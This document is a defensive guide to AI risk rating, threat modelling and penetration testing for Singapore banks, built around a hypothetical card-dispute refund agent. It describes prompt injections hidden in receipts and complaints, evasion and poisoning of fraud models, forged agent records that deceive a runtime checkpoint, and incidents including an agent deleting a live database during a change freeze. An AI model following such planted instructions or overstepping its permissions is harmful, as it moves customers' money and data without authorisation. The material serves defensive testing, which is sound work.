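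The consortium's handbook recommends asking suppliers whether a product contains AI or connects to it, particularly when a contract comes up for renewal. A bank shouldn't wait for renewal if the product holds customer data. It can also check its inventory by picking 30 software products at random and looking through their settings and release notes. If six have unregistered AI features, about a fifth of the bank's software may have them, although a sample of 30 gives only a rough estimate.

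### Turning a risk rating into a depth of test

Risk materiality is a firm's rating of how much harm an AI use could cause, and it determines how strong the controls and tests must be. MAS's draft named impact, complexity and reliance as the three factors. Hogan Lovells describes impact as the consequences of failure for the firm, its customers and others. Complexity depends on the technology, how the firm applies it and the data. Reliance covers how much autonomy the system has and how closely people oversee it.

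A bank has to turn these factors into its own scale. In the example below, it scores each factor from 1 to 5 and adds the scores. A total of 3 to 6 is low, 7 to 10 is medium and 11 to 15 is high.

| System | Impact | Complexity | Reliance | Total | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card-dispute agent | 4 | 4 | 5 | 13 | High |
| Research summariser | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | Low |
| Summariser with access to customer complaints | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | Medium |
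| Summariser that can also send emails | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | High |

The agent scores 4 for impact because it can read card accounts and the bank has not limited the number of refunds. It gets the maximum for reliance because nobody approves a refund of S$500 or less. The research summariser also uses a language model, so its complexity is not much lower. But it works on published reports, it has no tools, and an analyst who doubts a summary can open the original.

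Now suppose the complaints department asks the IT staff to connect the summariser to the complaints mailbox. The tool can then read personal data, and any member of the public can put text into its prompt by writing to the bank. Later, the department lets it send acknowledgements to customers. An attacker could then write a complaint with hidden instructions telling the tool to email other customers' complaints to an outside address. The rating has gone from low to high, although the model hasn't changed. The bank should therefore rate a system again whenever its permissions or data sources change. The most dependable way to enforce this is for the staff who grant access to refuse any request without an up-to-date rating.

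The bank can also lower a rating. If staff had to approve every refund, the agent's reliance score might fall to 2 and its impact score to 3, for a total of 9 and a medium rating. The lower rating would be justified only if staff actually checked each refund, and an employee who has to approve 300 a day may start approving them without checking.

The rating then determines how thoroughly the system is tested. A hidden instruction that succeeds in a share *p* of attempts has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ of succeeding at least once in *n* independent attempts. Suppose the bank wants a 95 per cent chance of seeing a success. For a low-rated system, it might aim to catch instructions that work at least 10 per cent of the time, which takes 29 attempts with each wording. For a medium-rated system it could aim for 5 per cent, which takes 59 attempts, and for a high-rated one 1 per cent, which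 takes 299. The kind of test should also depend on the rating. A standard set of attacks and a check of permissions may be enough for the research summariser, while the dispute agent needs testers who adapt their attacks, and a new test when the model changes.

Two safeguards make such a scale more reliable. The first is to have the rating checked by people other than the system's owner, who benefits from a low rating because it means less testing and an earlier launch. ASIFMA suggested using the three lines of defence, which banks already use for other risks. The business unit would propose the rating, the risk department would challenge it, and internal audit would check that the process worked. The second safeguard is to ask how easily an attacker can reach the system, which none of the three factors measures directly. A tool that reads strangers' emails should be tested before one with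 the same total score that reads only the bank's own records.

### ASIFMA's objections and MAS's position

ASIFMA warned that keeping a full record for every use case, model, system and third-party feature could create an "immense operational burden" and discourage firms from adopting AI. It proposed full entries for higher-risk uses and minimal fields for the rest. It also wanted international groups to be able to keep a single global or regional inventory. It asked which uses count as relevant to Singapore, for example when a global platform serves hardly any Singapore customers. It also asked whether the inventory still had to include tools that the draft largely exempted, such as simple research summarisers.

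Shorter entries for minor tools are reasonable, and the US standards institute NIST similarly advises organisations to match the resources they give their AI inventories to their risk priorities. But even a short entry must include the tool's data sources and permissions. Without them, nobody would have noticed that the research summariser had become a high-risk system. For the same reason, the bank should list the summariser from the start, even if the guidelines exempt it.

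According to Tan, MAS has addressed the burden only in general terms, saying that firms should work out how best to meet its expectations given the nature and scale of their AI use. This gives a bank grounds for keeping short entries for minor tools, but it should check the final text for compulsory fields before deleting columns.

On complexity, most of ASIFMA's members wanted impact and reliance to determine the rating, with a system's technical characteristics and novelty only adjusting it. For example, on the scale above, a simple scorecard that decides loan applications might score 5 for impact, 1 for complexity and 4 for reliance, a total of 10. A language model that drafts the staff newsletter might score 2, 4 and 2, a total of 8. Both would be rated medium, although an error in the scorecard could wrongly refuse thousands of people a loan. Without complexity, their scores would be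 further apart, with 9 out of 10 for the scorecard and 4 for the newsletter tool.

ASIFMA is right about this use of complexity, because complexity is more helpful for choosing the kind of test. A bank that wants to keep the sum could also give a high rating to any system that scores 5 for impact. Either method can meet MAS's final expectation of proportionality to risk, but the bank should confirm whether the final text still requires complexity as a factor. If the bank records the three scores separately, it can change the formula without scoring every system again.

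ASIFMA argued that a firm should not have to meet life-cycle expectations for AI that runs entirely inside a supplier's operations if the firm did not buy, configure or manage that AI. It wanted responsibility to depend on control, much as cloud contracts divide security work between the customer and the host, and proposed a dialogue about where a firm's responsibility should end.

MAS did not accept that limit. CNA reported that its final guidelines hold firms accountable for third-party AI in the services they deliver. If a call centre working for a bank uses AI to summarise customers' calls, the bank is accountable even if it never bought an AI product. ASIFMA still has a practical point, because a bank with hundreds of suppliers can't examine how each one uses AI. The bank can start with suppliers that hold customer data or can act on accounts, and send less data to any that won't answer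 its questions.

### What a bank can test when a supplier runs the model

The dispute agent's model runs on another company's computers, but much of the system belongs to the bank or is open to its testers. The testers can attack the standing instructions, the route that emails and receipts take into the prompt, the permissions on the refund tool, and the filters that screen incoming and outgoing text. They can also send the model hostile text and study the output. They usually can't examine the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its output) or its training data.

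This matters most for poisoning. If someone tampered with the training data so that a rare phrase made the model approve any request, the bank's testers would find the flaw only if they happened to use that phrase. A bank that runs a downloadable model on its own computers has the weights but often not the training data, and studying the weights does not reliably reveal such a flaw. A limit enforced outside the model, such as the checkpoint on repeated refunds, protects the bank better because it works whatever caused the model to order the refunds.

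According to Mondaq, MAS's draft expected firms to test third-party AI in their own use case and with their own data, and to do compensatory testing where a supplier discloses too little. ASIFMA asked what would count as too little, especially for commercial or open-source models. A bank can settle this by listing the security questions it needs answered and deciding what to do about each one the supplier leaves open. For example, if the supplier won't say whether it has tested the model against hidden text in images, the bank can run that test itself with several hundred doctored receipts. No practical amount of testing will make up for a supplier's refusal to describe the training data, so in that case the bank has to restrict what the model can do.

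Fintech News Singapore reports that suppliers often decline to describe their training data because they consider it commercially sensitive, and that most firms have no set procedure for responding. It suggests a one-page policy stating what information the firm requires, what it will accept instead, and who can approve a product when the answers are incomplete. One substitute is an indemnity, a promise to cover certain losses. An indemnity doesn't prevent an attack, and its terms may be narrow. One that covers copyright claims, for example, wouldn't reimburse the bank for false refunds.

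### Contract rights and notice of changes

Testers need written permission before they attack anything that belongs to a supplier. Unauthorised access to a computer is a crime in Singapore under the Computer Misuse Act. A supplier's standard terms may also forbid attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and the supplier's abuse detection could suspend the account during a test. If the live agent used the same account, the suspension would shut down the bank's dispute service.

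The contract should state which systems the bank may attack, how many queries it may send, whom to call if something breaks, and how quickly the supplier must fix serious findings. It should also guarantee a test environment with the same model version and filters as the live service. If the bank's contract is with a software firm that rents the model from another company, the software firm's permission alone may not cover the model, so the bank has to ask the software firm to obtain matching rights from the model's host. According to Mondaq, MAS's draft called for supply chain assessments and for contract clauses such as audit rights and notice when a supplier introduces AI. In the European Union, DORA requires contracts for critical or important functions to give the financial firm rights of access, inspection and audit, and to oblige the supplier to cooperate in threat-led penetration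 testing where the financial firm has to undergo it.

Fintech News Singapore recommends a contract clause requiring suppliers to give notice of new AI features, significant retraining and changes in how they handle data, and expects most suppliers to agree if asked. But ASIFMA's members complained, according to its letter, that third-party AI products often change without notice. ASIFMA asked MAS to focus the notice requirement on providers of general-purpose models that have a direct contract with the firm. That would leave out the document system that gained a question-answering box. It might even leave out the dispute agent, because the bank has no direct contract with the company that runs the model.

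Notice of a model change also has limited value unless the bank can keep using the old version while it tests the new one. A bank that learns the model changed last night is already running an untested agent. If testing takes three weeks and repairs take two, the old version must stay available for at least five weeks. The supplier may also alter a filter without changing the version number. The bank can look for such changes by sending the model the same set of prompts every night, including some known attacks, and comparing the results with earlier ones.

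### Test reports, pooled tests and the limits of assurance

Suppliers often offer reports of their own tests instead of access. A useful report gives the model version and settings, the attacks tried, the number of attempts and success rate for each, and any remaining flaws. The main limitation of these reports is that the supplier tested a different system from the one the institution uses. A model may resist 99 per cent of injection attempts in the supplier's laboratory, but it was tested there without a refund tool, and a fraudster who submits a claim a hundred times may still succeed.

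The MindForge handbook includes a template for suppliers' disclosures, called the AI Card, which covers the model's description, intended use, technical limitations, monitoring and training data. The consortium encourages firms to adapt it. For security, a bank should add the date and results of the last adversarial test and how much notice the bank will get before the model changes.

When a supplier won't show its controls to customers, an outside auditor can examine them on the bank's behalf, but the bank then needs to know what the auditor examined. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is evidence that the supplier organises its AI work as the standard requires, but it doesn't show that instructions injected into a receipt will fail to trigger a refund.

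In a pooled test, several firms share one examination of a supplier they all use. DORA allows this for threat-led penetration testing if a test by a single firm might harm the supplier's other customers or expose their data. The supplier hires an external tester, and one of the financial firms directs the work. Pooling suits hosted models because it spares the supplier dozens of near-identical tests and lets smaller banks take part in a test they couldn't obtain alone. But it covers only what the banks have in common, so each bank still has to test its own prompts, data connections and permissions, through which a flaw in the shared model can cause a loss.

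The United Kingdom also supervises some suppliers directly. Under the critical third parties regime, the Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority then oversee the services that matter to the financial system. Their rules, in force since January 2025, require a designated supplier to manage its risks, test its resilience, report serious incidents and give its financial customers enough information to manage their own risks.

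A bank gets better information from a designated supplier but remains responsible for how it uses the service. The rules also bar the supplier from suggesting that designation amounts to the regulators' approval. The regime focuses on failures large enough to affect many firms. If fraudsters used doctored receipts to take S$100,000 from one bank's dispute agent, the company hosting the model might suffer no disruption and have nothing to report.

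## Building a threat model for one AI system

The inventory entry for the card-dispute agent records what the agent is and what it can access. A threat model builds on that entry to describe how somebody could use the agent to cause a loss. The team writing it should include a developer who knows how the software builds its prompts, a fraud investigator, and someone from card operations who knows which claims staff find suspicious. Security staff working alone may find the technical flaws but miss ways to get money out.

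### Scope, data flows and trust boundaries

The team first writes down what the threat model covers. Here it covers everything from the arrival of a claim to the posting of a refund, using version 4 of the hosted model. It excludes the bank's mail server and main card system, which have their own threat models. Each exclusion needs a named owner, or two teams may each assume the other is dealing with it.

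Next, the team follows one claim through the system:

1. A customer's email and receipt arrive in the disputes mailbox.
2. Software converts the image of the receipt into text.
3. The software fetches relevant passages from a folder of the bank's refund policies.
4. It combines these with the standing instructions and sends the prompt to the hosted model.
5. The model outputs a request to look up the card account, and the result goes into the next prompt.
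6. The model outputs a refund order, and the payment system carries it out.

This exercise has already found a mistake. The inventory entry doesn't mention the policy folder, which 60 employees can edit.

The team then marks the trust boundaries. The customer's email and the policy passages cross one when they enter the prompt. The account lookup crosses another, because the bank's card records include charge descriptions chosen by merchants. In its risk map for AI agents, Google calls the point where inputs enter the system critical and advises developers to separate system instructions from other text, often with special control tokens. This helps, but the model may still follow a stranger's instructions. The bank can enforce a firm boundary only between the model and its tools, where ordinary code can check each request before carrying it out. The team should apply David C's worst case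 to anyone who can write to any part of the prompt, and assume that person controls every tool the model can call.

### Assets and attackers

The assets are whatever the bank would not want to lose, including the money available for refunds, the card records, the dispute service and the records that show why the agent paid each claim.

Describing attackers by what they can reach is more useful than describing them by their skill. Any cardholder can send a claim. A fraud gang can send claims from many accounts, some opened with stolen identities. A merchant can put text on a receipt. An employee, or a thief with an employee's password, can edit the policy folder. A criminal who breaks into the software firm may be able to send refund orders without going through the model.

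Customers' own AI agents are a newer source of claims. In November 2026 MAS chief Chia Der Jiun warned consumers not to give agents the login details of their financial accounts (Goh, 2026, *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). MAS plans a common "know your agent" protocol to let customers' agents and financial institutions exchange trusted information. Until that protocol exists, the bank may be unable to tell a customer from software using her password. A web page could hijack that software and make it file false claims in an honest customer's name, so a long and clean account history is now weaker evidence that a claim is honest.

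### Finding threats with the standard catalogues

Microsoft engineers devised STRIDE in the late 1990s for ordinary software. The letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action when no record proves it), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one shouldn't have). The team considers all six threats at each step of the data flow. For example, it asks whether someone could file a claim as another customer at the mailbox, or alter a rule in the policy folder. Repudiation is easy to overlook. If the bank keeps the refund order but not the receipt text that led to it, investigators can't show that a customer planted an instruction in the receipt.

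STRIDE covers the infrastructure around a model thoroughly, but attacks on the model itself fit its categories poorly. Prompt injection is partly tampering and partly elevation of privilege, because it lets a stranger use the refund tool. STRIDE has no category for evasion. For example, a thief who uses a stolen card at the cardholder's usual supermarket has spoofed the cardholder, but no category covers making the payment look normal to a fraud model.

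NIST's 2025 taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, fills much of that gap. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage of learning they affect. For a fraud model, the team can use it to ask whether a gang can alter the training data or only its own payments, and whether the gang sees the model's scores or only which payments are declined. It helps much less with business processes, such as who may raise the refund limit.

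MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers have used against AI or that researchers have demonstrated. The techniques are arranged by stage of attack, from reconnaissance to final harm. Open Security Architecture, a library of security designs, links ATLAS's prompt injection technique, AML.T0051, to controls that screen an agent's inputs. ATLAS is most useful for writing out a whole attack. For example, a gang might read the bank's claims page, open accounts, send a harmless hidden instruction to see whether the agent follows it, and only then ask for money. The bank could catch the gang at any of these steps. However, the bank can't use ATLAS to estimate how often anyone will try such an attack, and the catalogue doesn't include techniques nobody has reported. MITRE revises the catalogue, so the team should record which release it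 used.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, publishes one list for language-model applications and another for agents. OWASP (2026) released the current language-model list on 3 August 2026. It ranks prompt injection first, sensitive information disclosure second and excessive agency (giving a system more power than it needs) third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Excessive agency was previously sixth. The list also includes unbounded consumption, in which heavy use runs up costs or slows a service. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the ranking is still based mainly on a vote, but OWASP also analysed real incidents for the first time and found that they didn't match the vote in places. A bank shouldn't treat the order as a measure of its own risks.

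The agent list dates from December 2025. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains its first entry, agent goal hijack, as malicious content altering an agent's objectives or decisions. Giskard's *OWASP Top 10 for agentic applications 2026* (2025) sets out other entries, including tool misuse, privilege abuse and memory poisoning. The team can skip insecure communication between agents, since this system has only one agent. "Human-agent trust exploitation" deserves more attention because claims above S$500 go to an employee, who may read the agent's summary and never open the receipt. A hidden instruction could therefore make the agent describe a false S$5,000 claim as verified.

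The European Financial Services Round Table's *Security Risks in Agentic AI for Finance* (2026), written by security staff at European banks and insurers, describes six risks with examples. In one example, an attacker manipulates a customer-service agent that has a refund tool into sending a large sum to an outside account. Another risk is that agents store past decisions and treat them as authority for later ones. If the dispute agent kept notes on customers, one successful false claim could make the next one more likely to succeed.

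The catalogues overlap so much that using all of them at every step wastes time. STRIDE suits the first pass over the diagram, and the team can then use the OWASP agent list to find much of what STRIDE misses. The team can leave ATLAS until it has chosen which attacks to describe in detail.

### Rating the threats to the card-dispute agent

Suppose the agent grants 6,000 refunds a month and refuses 500 claims, which average S$80 each. Card operations checks total refunds once a month. A gang with 20 card accounts files ten false claims of S$499 through each account in one month. In the table, "likely" means at least once a year, "possible" once in one to ten years, and "unlikely" less often. A residual risk is high if one episode could cost S$50,000 or more and no existing control would stop or reveal it the same day. It is low if the cost would be under S$20,000, and medium otherwise.

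| Threat and route | Harm | Likelihood | Existing control | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction: white text on a receipt makes the model order a refund | S$499 a claim; S$99,800 for 200 | Likely | S$500 limit per refund | High |
| Refunds just under the limit: the gang files 200 plausible lies with no hidden text | S$99,800 | Likely | S$500 limit; monthly check | High |
| Poisoned policy: someone with a staff login edits the refund rules, and the model grants claims it should refuse | S$40,000 a month | Possible | Only 60 employees can edit the folder | Medium |
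| Data leak: injected text makes the agent reply with other customers' transactions | S$50,000 for 2,000 customers | Possible | Supplier's output filter | High |
| Address change: injected text redirects a victim's post, and a thief orders a new card | S$50,000 for ten cards | Possible | Immediate text message to the customer | Medium |
| Misleading summary: an employee approves a false claim that the agent calls verified | S$50,000 for ten claims | Possible | Employee can open the receipt | Medium |
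| Stolen login: a thief inside the software firm sends orders straight to the payment system | S$500,000 for 1,000 orders in a night | Unlikely | Payment system accepts orders only from the firm's servers | High |
| Flooding: an attacker sends 200,000 long emails to run up the model bill | S$10,000 | Possible | Spam filter | Low |

The estimated cost of a leak includes S$25 per customer for a notice and a new card, but excludes fines and lost business. The output filter doesn't lower the leak's rating because the supplier designed it to block offensive text, so it would let a list of card payments through. The login threat also stays high because a thief inside the software firm would be using the approved servers.

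The likelihood column is the least reliable part of the threat model. The European Financial Services Round Table acknowledges that the likelihood and impact of agent risks are hard to assess while the technology is so new. The bank can still get some evidence from its records of false claims made before it had the agent, which show how many people try to cheat the dispute process. The access each attack requires also limits who could carry it out. Any cardholder can upload a doctored receipt, but poisoning the policy folder takes a staff login.

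A team can often decide whether a control is worth having by estimating a range for the likelihood of an attack, without agreeing on an exact figure. Suppose the team thinks that a gang will attempt the S$99,800 fraud somewhere between once every two years and three times a year. The expected annual loss is then between S$49,900 and S$299,400. A control that prevents four-fifths of the loss would save at least S$39,920 a year. If it costs S$30,000 a year to run, it is worth having even at the low end of the range.

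### Choosing controls

The effect of a limit on repeated refunds depends on how strict it is. If the payment system refused a third refund to the same account within a week, the gang could still collect two a week from each of 20 accounts. Over four weeks, that would be 160 refunds worth S$79,840, only a fifth less than before. A limit of two a month would cut the total to 40 refunds, or S$19,960. Honest customers with a third claim would have to wait for an employee.

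The bank can also make the refund tool check a customer's claim against the card records. If a customer says she was charged twice, code outside the model can refuse the refund unless the records show two equal charges from the same merchant, neither already refunded. A hidden instruction can't create the second charge. This check can't catch a false claim that goods never arrived, because the card records look the same whether or not the parcel came.

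In its refund example, the European Financial Services Round Table proposes code that blocks any refund above a set amount or to a changed bank account. Neither rule would stop a S$499 refund to the gang's own cards. Its advice to write down the possible bypasses of every control is more useful here. The gang could get round the monthly limit by opening more accounts, so the bank might also count refunds by phone number and device. The gang could get round the duplicate-charge check by actually buying the same item twice and calling one purchase a mistake, and the bank would have to ask the merchant to catch that.

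The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025) offers a wider choice of controls, based on more than thirty uses at member banks. Its nine guardrails are governance and training, filtering, customised model design, red teaming (deliberately provoking a system into misbehaving), prompt design, monitoring and validation, human review, user feedback, and telling users that they are dealing with AI. The association rates filtering and prompt design as simpler to implement and customised model design as the hardest. It advises banks to match the guardrails to the risk and not to deploy an application they can't afford to run responsibly.

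Two of the guardrails, filters and human review, apply directly to the dispute agent. Filters can look for set phrases, score text with a model, or pass it to a second language model for checking. A filter that strips out invisible text would stop an instruction printed in white, but a fraudster can print the same instruction in black, and a second language model may follow it too. The association gives reimbursement approvals as an example of a critical interaction that may need comprehensive human oversight, but the bank's agent pays up to S$500 without any.

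Reviewing all 6,000 refunds at five minutes each would take 500 hours a month, about the work of three full-time employees. Reviewing only those above S$400 would take far less time, but the gang could claim S$399 each time and still collect S$79,800. If staff instead checked a random one in 20, the gang would have no threshold to stay under. Staff could expect to see ten of its 200 claims, though they would still have to recognise them as false.

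The handbook is limited as a security guide because it covers risks in data management and recommends that other committees of the association deal with third-party risks, data loss and cybersecurity. It suggests that red teams look for harms such as privacy breaches, copyright violations, bias and hateful content, but doesn't mention unauthorised payments among its examples, so the bank has to add them. Its two worked cases, on summarising documents and generating code, don't involve payments either. The MindForge Consortium's *Emerging Risks and Opportunities of Generative AI for Banks*, an older list by the industry group behind MAS's AI toolkit, does include data poisoning, model manipulation and attacks that infer sensitive information, and the team can check its table against those.

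### The SAFR checkpoint for AI agents

In *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), the July 2026 white paper from MAS and industry, the agent's software submits a structured record called a governance envelope to the checkpoint before each action. The envelope states the proposed action, the reason for it and the supporting evidence. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components that handle the envelope. The first confirms that the action comes from a registered agent. The second, a controls repository, holds the institution's rules. The third, a "disposition engine", applies those rules and can deny the action, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically or let it proceed under observation. The fourth, an audit log, records the decision in a form that shows any later tampering.

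*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) gives five factors that guide the choice among those outcomes: how reversible the action is, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect a customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. A single false refund of S$499 would raise little concern on most of these because it is small, harms no customer, and falls within the authority the bank gave the agent. A checkpoint with the bank's present rules would probably execute it, so the bank still needs the duplicate-charge check and the monthly limit, and SAFR provides a place to put them.

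The envelope can also be false. Boksic reports the paper's warning that a sophisticated injection could fabricate a consistent account of the agent's actions. For example, the dispute agent's record might list two matching charges when the agent had found only one. Boksic proposes keeping a separate record of the requests that actually passed between systems. He writes for a company that sells such recording, but his reasoning is sound. The bank can go further by having the checkpoint look up the charges itself.

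Institutions can build the checkpoint into the agent or put a gateway in front of their systems to intercept the agent's requests, according to Fintech News Singapore. A gateway suits this bank better because the software firm doesn't have to rewrite the agent, and the gateway can still block an order if the agent's own record is false. The gateway would have to be the only route to the refund tool, because otherwise the thief with the stolen login could go around it.

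*MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* (Lim, 2026) reports that the paper includes case studies involving Ant, OCBC, Visa and Mastercard. They show that the design can fit real workflows, but not that it withstands an attacker. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) points out that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and does not anticipate either. A bank that adopts SAFR gains a useful control but can't present it to MAS as proof of compliance.

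### From each threat to a test and an alert

Every threat that remains after the bank has chosen its controls should lead to at least one test and one monitoring rule. Without a test, nobody knows whether the control works, and without a rule nobody will notice when it stops working. The bank removes the address permission, which the agent never needed, and accepts the risk of flooding. The others give results like these:

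| Threat | Test case | Monitoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | Upload 299 doctored receipts for each wording; no refund may go out without a matching duplicate charge | Alert on any refund order that fails the check |
| Refunds just under the limit | File ten claims from each of 20 test accounts; only two per account may pass | Count refunds of S$450 to S$500 by account, phone and device |
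| Poisoned policy | Change a rule in a test copy of the folder and see whether the agent follows it | Alert on edits without a second person's approval |
| Data leak | Write as test customer A and ask for B's transactions | Alert when the agent looks up an account other than the sender's |
| Misleading summary | Give staff false claims with confident summaries and count the approvals | Compare a sample of summaries with the receipts |
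| Stolen login | Send a refund order without using the model | Alert on refunds with no matching model output |

The testers and the system's owner need to agree on what counts as failure before each test starts, or they will argue about it afterwards. They can leave the number of attempts needed for a convincing result to the penetration testing stage, and the alert thresholds will need adjusting once the system is live.

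Testers can easily leave out the misleading summary test because it targets an employee. If staff approve eight of ten false claims, changing the model won't be enough. The approval screen could show the receipt and card records first, and the agent's summary only after the employee has made a provisional decision.

### A shorter threat model for fraud scoring

The fraud-scoring model has no tools and does not process instructions, so the OWASP lists add little and NIST's taxonomy is the better guide. A gang chooses the amount, time and merchant of each payment but has less control over the cardholder's location history or registered phone. The gang sees whether each payment is approved or declined, but not its score.

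Evasion is the main threat because the gang can attempt it with every stolen card and learns within seconds whether the payment was approved. Suppose the gang attempts 2,000 payments a month, averaging S$150 each, and the model blocks 80 per cent. The 400 that pass cost S$60,000. If the gang learns to imitate cardholders' habits and the block rate falls to 50 per cent, 1,000 pass and the loss rises to S$150,000. Extraction belongs in the same entry because it is a step towards evasion.

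Lowering the threshold at which the model blocks a payment would catch more of these, but it would also block more honest payments. If the bank handles a million honest payments a month, wrongly blocking another 0.5 per cent would stop 5,000 more. Asking for approval in the cardholder's banking app is better for doubtful payments, because a thief can't get that approval by choosing a more ordinary amount. The test case should give testers only the access and information a gang has. They may change the merchant and time of a payment but not the cardholder's history, and they can see that a payment was declined but not its score. The monitoring rule might flag bursts of small payments across many cards, a common sign of probing.

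Poisoning is slower, and the gang has to spend money on genuine purchases for months before it learns whether the attack has worked. The bank should still list it and, before each retraining, check whether newly opened accounts supply an unusual share of the payments labelled genuine. A simpler threat is that an employee raises the threshold for an accomplice's card. Most catalogues of AI attacks omit this threat, but a team using STRIDE would find it under tampering.

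### Attacks on record

Public evidence is strongest for attacks on face recognition. A New Jersey man committed fraud by getting false licences past ID.me's checks. In another case, recorded in MITRE ATLAS, two people in China used a hijacked phone camera to feed manipulated video to a local tax system's face check. They then issued false invoices and collected about US$77 million. Neither victim was a bank, but banks use the same kind of check to open accounts.

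Cases involving agents that hold money are rarer, and several come from cryptocurrency. In November 2024 the developers of Freysa, an experimental agent, instructed it never to release its funds and invited the public to persuade it otherwise, for a fee per attempt. The sender of the 482nd message won about US$47,000 by telling the agent that its transfer function was for receiving money. In March 2025 a thief took about US$106,000 from another agent, AIXBT, by breaking into its control dashboard and queuing orders there. This route is similar to the stolen login in the table above.

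OWASP's agent list draws on real incidents from 2025, according to Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which gives three examples from outside finance. An attacker compromised Amazon Q, a coding assistant with more than 950,000 installations. Researchers showed that EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, let them extract data without the victim clicking anything. At Replit, an agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, with no attacker involved. Only the Amazon case is evidence of what criminals are attempting, but a bank should defend against all three kinds of event.

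Evasion of bank fraud models is documented mostly in research. In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), Michele Carminati and colleagues trained substitute models on real banking data and crafted fraudulent transactions that several detectors accepted. Criminals have good reason to do something similar, but a bank that misses a fraudulent payment seldom learns whether the thief studied its model or was lucky. The refund and invoice attacks that the European Financial Services Round Table describes are illustrations, so a threat model shouldn't cite them as incidents.

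For the dispute agent, the public cases show that attackers can use prompt injection to move money. They don't provide a usable rate for attacks on banks, partly because banks rarely publish their losses. The team should therefore base its likelihood range on the bank's own fraud figures and use the public cases to check that it hasn't missed an attack route.

### How threat models fail

The most common omission is the agent's permissions. Teams that think of the system as "the model" will list wrong answers, offensive replies and leaked instructions, and may never ask what the agent's login can do. The team found the address-change threat only because somebody exported the login's full list of permissions and wrote a threat entry for each permission that could be used to change a record or move money.

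Other threat models were right when the team wrote them but have since gone out of date. The agent's policy folder was added after the bank made the inventory entry, and the supplier replaced version 3 of the model with version 4 after the last test. The European Financial Services Round Table warns that changes in tools, prompts and policies can give an agent more autonomy than anyone approved. An annual review would leave such a change unexamined for up to a year. As with risk ratings, each change should trigger an update. Nobody should add a tool, a data source or a model version until the threat model's owner has recorded its effect. A new kind of fraud at another bank, or an unexpected finding in a penetration test, should also prompt an update.

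Likelihood scores can hide large differences in expected cost. Many firms rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two, so a rare theft that scores 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact gets the same total, 10, as a frequent nuisance that scores 5 and 2. But if the theft would cost S$5 million once in ten years and the nuisance costs S$1,000 ten times a year, their expected annual costs are S$500,000 and S$10,000, a fiftyfold difference. The scores also look the same whether they came from three years of fraud records or from a guess in a meeting, so the team should write the source and date beside each likelihood, and write "unknown" where it has neither.

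## Running a penetration test on an AI system and reading the result

Penetration testers next run the test cases from the card-dispute agent's threat model, each of which has an agreed definition of failure. Much of the work is the same as for any banking system. The main difference is that the result of an attack on the model is a success rate, and it is easy to conclude too much from a test in which no attack succeeded.

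### What the TRM Guidelines ask for

MAS added a section on cyber security assessment when it revised the TRM Guidelines in 2021, according to PwC's *Revisions to guidelines on technology risk management*. Section 13.1 covers vulnerability assessment, a search for weaknesses without necessarily exploiting them. MAS (2021) expects firms to do this regularly, and more often for critical or exposed systems. The search should cover at least weak security settings, open network ports and application flaws, as well as common web flaws for web-based systems.

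In Section 13.2, MAS asks for a combination of black-box and grey-box penetration tests on online financial services. Black-box testers start with only what an outsider could find out, while grey-box testers also get some inside information, such as a design document. MAS wants firms to test the live production environment, with proper safeguards, because this gives a more accurate picture. A system directly accessible from the internet needs a test at least once a year or whenever it undergoes a major change. MAS also suggests bug bounty programmes, in which a firm rewards outside hackers for reporting flaws.

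Both sections apply to the dispute agent, but neither mentions AI. The model is in scope even though the firm rents it, because MAS treats hardware, software and data that service providers use for the firm as the firm's information assets.

Two phrases in section 13.2 need interpretation. The bank should treat the agent as "directly accessible" from the internet, even though customers' emails go through the bank's mail server first. The server passes a stranger's text to the model unchanged, so it offers no protection against prompt injection. Section 13.2 also does not define a major change. A new model can alter the agent's response to every claim, so it is hard to call the replacement minor.

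The Association of Banks in Singapore (ABS) sets out a fuller procedure in its *Penetration Testing Guidelines* (2024), which covers planning, discovery, attack, reporting and retesting. ABS offers the guidelines as advice on method, not for compliance, so a bank that follows them still has to check its test against what MAS expects.

### Scope, permission and where to run the test

The test has the same scope as the threat model, from the disputes mailbox to the refund tool, and includes the screen where staff approve larger claims. The bank's written authorisation should name the testers, the dates, the accounts they may use, the most money they may move and the people who can stop the test. The supplier's permission has to cover the same dates and the test's volume of queries.

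MAS's preference for live testing is awkward for an agent that pays out money. The agent handles about 6,500 claims a month, and 3,000 hostile ones would delay honest customers. The bank can run most of the attempts on a copy and then confirm the important findings on the live system. The copy needs the same model version, standing instructions, filters and settings, but with invented customers and a dummy payment ledger. On the live system, the testers could file 100 claims through card accounts that the bank opened for the purpose, with total refunds capped at S$5,000. Live testing is still worthwhile because copies are rarely exact, and the copy's policy folder, for example, may be three months old.

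Live testing can also contaminate training data. If testers put disguised fraudulent payments through the fraud-scoring model and nobody disputes them, the bank may label them genuine and train the next version on them. The testers should keep a list of every test payment so that the bank can remove them all from the training data.

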